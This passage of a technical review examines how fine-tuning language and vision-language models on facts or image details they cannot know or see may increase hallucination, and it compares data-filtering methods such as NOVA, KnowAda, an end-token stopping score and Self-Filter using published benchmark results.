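Suppose 60% of a dataset's car park photographs show an extinguisher, the responses mention it if and only if it is there, and the student can never detect it. Unless the student memorises the images, it minimises its average loss by giving the mention a 60% probability for every car park. If it then always writes the most likely description, it will mention an extinguisher every time and be wrong about the 40% of photographs without one, even though every training response was true.

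The second step follows from how SFT works. The last two steps are less certain, because a student model might memorise the unusual details without changing how it describes anything else.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from a text-only experiment. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before training, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each of ten different prompts. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

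They trained a separate model on each category and tested all the models on the same new questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Category | Answers before training | Share of questions | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer always right | 24% | 40.5 | 40.0 |
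| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some random samples right | 17% | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The model trained on unknown facts got much worse at recalling facts it already knew. On test questions from the HighlyKnown category, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. None of the test questions appeared in that data, so the model hadn't simply learned new answers to them.

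Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of known and unknown facts. A simple equation predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Raising U by 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. The effect was smaller for types of question that weren't in the training data (a coefficient of −3.0 for U). Training on unknown locations made the model worse at seemingly unrelated questions about founders, which supports the last step of the argument.

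However, the harm appeared late in training. Models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point. Multimodal models often go through their instruction data only two or three times, which may be too few to cause this kind of harm. But the number of passes isn't directly comparable, because a large image dataset contains thousands of similar small details, and a student model could learn to guess at them in a single pass.

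Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, so a filter that keeps only examples the student already gets right every time is probably too strict.

### Later explanations

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that other controlled studies have found the same basic effect in short answers, long texts and individual claims within instruction data. These studies are useful support because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short answers.

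The reason for the effect is less settled. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that learning new facts damages existing knowledge. After a model learned that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new place had a code like "Loc_fcfb42" instead of a realistic name, this didn't happen, even with many new facts.

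The result suggests that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already has. If training on unknown facts instead taught a general habit of making unsupported claims, the coded names should have caused errors too. The result doesn't fully rule out a learned habit, because a model could learn to guess only about names that look real. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that learning a new fact makes its answer more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

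If interference is the cause, a developer could keep the unfamiliar facts and change the training method instead of filtering. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes limiting how far the model's outputs drift from their original distribution. This let the model learn new facts with fewer errors about old ones. *PRISM* (2026) describes other alternatives to filtering, such as training on softer targets instead of treating each word in the response as certain.

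### NOVA: selecting familiar text

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a filter called NOVA, also for text. The student writes several responses to an instruction. NOVA takes the share of them that agree with the response in the dataset and divides it by a measure of how much they vary in meaning. A high score means that the student's responses are consistent and match the one in the dataset.

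A separate reward model scores each pair for quality, and NOVA ranks pairs by the average of their familiarity and quality ranks. Si and colleagues used NOVA to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with GPT-4 responses, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on the selection. FactScore measures how many of the claims in generated biographies are supported, and MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions.

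| Selection | FactScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting for familiarity alone gave by far the most accurate biographies, but the model became much worse at following instructions. Selecting on both scores still raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and not because the model stated fewer facts, as the number per biography rose slightly from 32.0 to 33.8. Si and colleagues didn't test a random 5% of the data for comparison, but three other selection methods scored between 46.7 and 47.2. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on less data.

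NOVA can't replace fact-checking. If the student model has firmly learned that SUV stands for "standard urban van", a response that repeats the error will look more familiar than one that corrects it.

### Removing pairs that discourage the model from stopping

For images, the equivalent of an unknown fact is a detail the student can't see. Yue, Zhang and Jin (*Less is More*, 2024) looked for responses that continue after the model has run out of things it can describe. A language model ends its answer with a special end token, to which it assigns a probability, p_end, at every position. If a response continues where the model would have stopped, training on it lowers p_end, and the model learns to keep writing.

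Yue and colleagues altered the images and text to test whether p_end reflects the image content. Adding noise to an image, which leaves less to describe, made the model more likely to stop. Adding a second image or hiding part of the text made it less likely to stop. This suggests that the model compares the text it has generated with the image.

Their filter gives each pair a score with two parts:

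- S_neg = −Σ log(1 − p_end), over all positions where the response continues
- S_pos = −Σ log p_end, over all positions where a response ends
- S = S_neg − S_pos

A high S means that the pair mostly discourages stopping. For example, a model might have a 0.6 probability of stopping after the second sentence, while the response continues and ends where p_end is 0.8. Ignoring the other positions, S_neg is 0.92 and S_pos is 0.22, so S is about 0.7. If the two probabilities were 0.05 and 0.3 instead, S would be about −1.2, and the pair would mainly teach the model to stop.

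Yue and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to score LLaVA's instruction data, removed different parts of it and trained the original LLaVA-7B on the rest. Recall is measured over the objects in the image.

| Pairs removed | Answer length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 63.7 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 45.5 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 58.9 |
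| Highest-scoring 30% | 49.2 | 29.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 |
| Random 20% | 68.9 | 35.5 | 11.8 | 61.9 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 100.6 | 46.6 | 18.9 | 68.6 |

Removing the 20% of pairs with the highest scores lowered CHAIRs by 8.4 points, while removing a random 20% had no effect. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs, which teach the model to stop generating, made answers much longer and raised CHAIRs to 46.6. The score therefore captures something that affects hallucination.

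Shorter answers explain part of the improvement. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, depends less directly on length. It fell from 13.8 to 10.6, but random removal also lowered it, to 11.8. Each result comes from a single training run. The lack of any gain at 10% is also hard to explain if the highest-scoring pairs are the most harmful.

The student didn't get better at recognising which objects were absent after filtering. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 63.8% to 59.7%, and it still answered "yes" far too often. This fits the method, which changes when a model stops writing but not how well it recognises what is in an image.

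### KnowAda: rewriting captions to match the student

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) removes individual details that the student can't see, rather than deleting whole pairs as Yue and colleagues do. Its method, KnowAda, resembles HalluciDoctor's cross-check, but has the student answer the questions and assumes the captions are true.

A language model first writes questions that the caption answers. The student answers each question several times from the image, and a language model marks the answers using the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

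difficulty = wrong answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

If a detail's difficulty is above a threshold, Gemini removes it from the caption or makes it vaguer. In a caption of a Las Vegas street, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles". In the car park example, if the student got the SUV's colour right nine times out of ten but noticed the extinguisher only three times, the difficulty would be 0.1 for the colour and 0.7 for the extinguisher. At the threshold of 0.2 used in the main experiments, the caption would keep the colour and lose the extinguisher.

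Yanuka and colleagues tested three small models on DOCCI, a collection of detailed captions written by people, and on captions of the same images by Gemini. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rewriting shortened the human captions from an average of 122 words to 81. People then judged what the trained models wrote. Each cell gives the result with the original captions, followed by the result with the rewritten ones. (The table leaves out TinyLLaVA with human captions because the published figures are inconsistent.)

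| Student and captions | False statements | Details covered | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA, Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma, human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
| PaliGemma, Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |

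With human captions, the share of false statements in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell by about half, but the descriptions also became half as long and covered a third fewer details. With Gemini's captions, it lost more than a quarter of the details for a much smaller gain in accuracy. TinyLLaVA improved without losing detail, while PaliGemma barely improved. These results come from only 20 images per model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

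A control experiment casts doubt on whether KnowAda works because it removes the details the student can't see. Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random instead. According to an automatic judge, the share of contradicted statements was 47.2% with the original captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% with KnowAda. Random removal therefore achieved more than 90% of KnowAda's reduction. KnowAda kept slightly more detail, with 25.8% coverage compared with 23.9% for random removal.

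Removing true details can reduce hallucination, but whether the student could see those details seems to matter much less. This fits the idea that long captions teach a model to write more than it can support. It is weaker evidence that unseen details are especially harmful. The student's ability to answer a question may also be a poor measure of what it can see.

### Measuring how much each word depends on the image

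Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured the influence of the image on every token in a response. They calculated a token's probability twice, once with the original image, v, and once with a version almost completely covered by noise, v*. The visual dependence of token yₜ is:

d(yₜ) = [p(yₜ | v) − p(yₜ | v*)] ÷ max[p(yₜ | v), p(yₜ | v*)]

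Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and Shen and colleagues use it to define three groups:

- **Image-positive** (0.25 or higher): the image makes the token more likely. If "black" has a probability of 0.8 with the clean image and 0.2 with the noisy one, d is 0.75.
- **Image-invariant** (from −0.25 up to 0.25): the image makes little difference, as with many grammatical words.
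- **Image-negative** (below −0.25): the image makes the token less likely. A token that rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when noise hides the image has a d of −0.4.

This differs from FineVision's visual dependency score, which rates how much a question needs the image. Because d measures relative change, it doesn't show whether the student sees a detail clearly. A token whose probability falls from 0.002 to 0.0001 has a d of 0.95, although it was very unlikely in both cases.

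To filter LLaVA's instruction data, Shen and colleagues added up d over all tokens in each response and ranked the pairs by the total. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B after removing pairs from either end of the ranking.

| Pairs removed | Answer length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.3 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 78.7 |
| Random 10% | 101.4 | 52.8 | 15.3 | 78.6 |
| Random 20% | 99.3 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 78.3 |
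| Lowest-scoring 10% | 99.6 | 49.2 | 14.2 | 78.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 100.2 | 46.8 | 13.3 | 78.4 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 100.8 | 44.4 | 12.9 | 76.9 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 102.5 | 48.4 | 14.5 | 75.2 |

Every removal reduced hallucination, even when the pairs were chosen at random. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs lowered CHAIRs by 3.6 points more than removing the same number at random, at both 10% and 20% removal, with almost no loss of recall. Removing the highest-scoring pairs lowered CHAIRs by 8.4 points more than random removal at 10% but only 2.0 points more at 20%, and recall fell. Shen and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring pairs contain both useful visual information and hallucinations.

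If removing either end of a ranking helps, the ranking probably isn't a simple measure of harm. The differences are also fairly small for single training runs. If the test used 500 images, which would fit the reported scores, the choice of images alone gives each CHAIRs score a margin of error of about 4 points.

The two filters for LLaVA's data also differ in the length of the responses they remove. From the average lengths before and after filtering, the 20% that Yue and colleagues removed must have averaged about 219, compared with 178 for the whole dataset. The highest-scoring 10% in Shen and colleagues' ranking averaged about 143, compared with 173 overall. Both filters reduced hallucination, even though one removed long responses and the other removed relatively short ones, so excess detail can't be the whole explanation.

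### Self-Filter and the value of hard examples

*Your Vision-Language Model Itself Is a Strong Filter* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) seems to take the opposite approach. Its method, Self-Filter, keeps the pairs that are hardest for the student. During a first round of training, a small network gives each pair a weight that multiplies the student's loss on that pair. Training reduces the total loss, so the network learns to give low weights to pairs with high losses. Self-Filter then selects the pairs with the lowest weights, with a penalty for choosing many similar ones.

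Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on 25,000 pairs from its 158,000.

| Training data | MMBench | MME | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 pairs | 24.0 | 1,133 | 45.3 |
| Random 25,000 | 30.7 | 1,093 | 43.9 |
| Easiest 25,000 | 24.1 | 962 | 43.0 |
| Hardest 25,000 | 38.5 | 1,218 | 45.9 |

Training on the hardest pairs was clearly better for general ability. On HallusionBench, models trained on them scored about 3 points higher than models trained on the easiest pairs, but hardly differently from models trained on the full dataset. Chen and colleagues didn't report CHAIR scores, so the effect on hallucination in long descriptions is unknown.

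In their examples, the five hardest pairs all concern surfing, and most consist largely of general advice, such as checking the weather and watching for rip currents. The easiest pairs include questions about how many people are in the image and what they are doing. The advice has a high loss because there are many ways to word it, but a student model needs very little from the image to write it and probably knows most of it already.

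Self-Filter doesn't contradict the idea that unseen details cause hallucination, because a short response about the extinguisher could be easy by its measure and still contain something the student can't see. But in practice the two approaches may often disagree about which pairs to keep, since Self-Filter tends to favour long responses and the stopping score tends to remove them. On MME, which both teams used with LLaVA-7B, Self-Filter raised the total by 85 points and the stopping score raised it by 24.

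Selection by pass rate is closer to a real conflict. The hardest subset of MMFineReason contains only questions that a small model failed in all four attempts, which Gekhman and colleagues might well have classed as unknown. But a worked solution also shows how to reach the answer, so a student can learn a method that applies to other questions, whereas a single fact or a barely visible object gives it much less to generalise from.

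### What a more cautious student loses

Filtering made answers less complete in several of these experiments. Recall fell in Yue and colleagues' best result and when Shen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pairs, and KnowAda's students usually covered fewer details. Completeness can also drop sharply with a related method, which Yue and colleagues developed to train on all the data without discouraging the model from stopping. When Shen and colleagues applied it to PaliGemma, CHAIRs fell from 51.0 to 15.8, but average answer length fell from 100.7 to 42.2 and recall from 76.3 to 56.1.

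Some of that loss is worthwhile. When Yue and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with this method, about 72% of the objects that disappeared from its descriptions were hallucinations. The other 28% were real, and leaving them out could matter to someone who can't see the image and relies on the description.

None of these experiments measured the longer-term risk that filtering to a student's present ability prevents it from improving. The student may get the extinguisher wrong because its vision encoder lost the object, which the usual LLaVA training can't fix because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Or the visual features may still contain the object, and the language model hasn't learned to use them. The student then needs true responses about extinguishers, but KnowAda would remove the detail in both cases. Testing for this risk would require training students on more examples of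 the details they miss and checking whether they recognise those details in new images.

As an alternative to deleting unknown questions, Gekhman and colleagues replaced their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. The model trained on relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. After 50 passes through the training data, the model trained on relabelled data was still as accurate on the questions it answered, while the other model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

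An image description could do the same by mentioning a small red object on the wall without identifying it. Similarly, KnowAda sometimes replaces a precise detail with a vaguer one, but Yanuka and colleagues didn't test this separately from deleting details.
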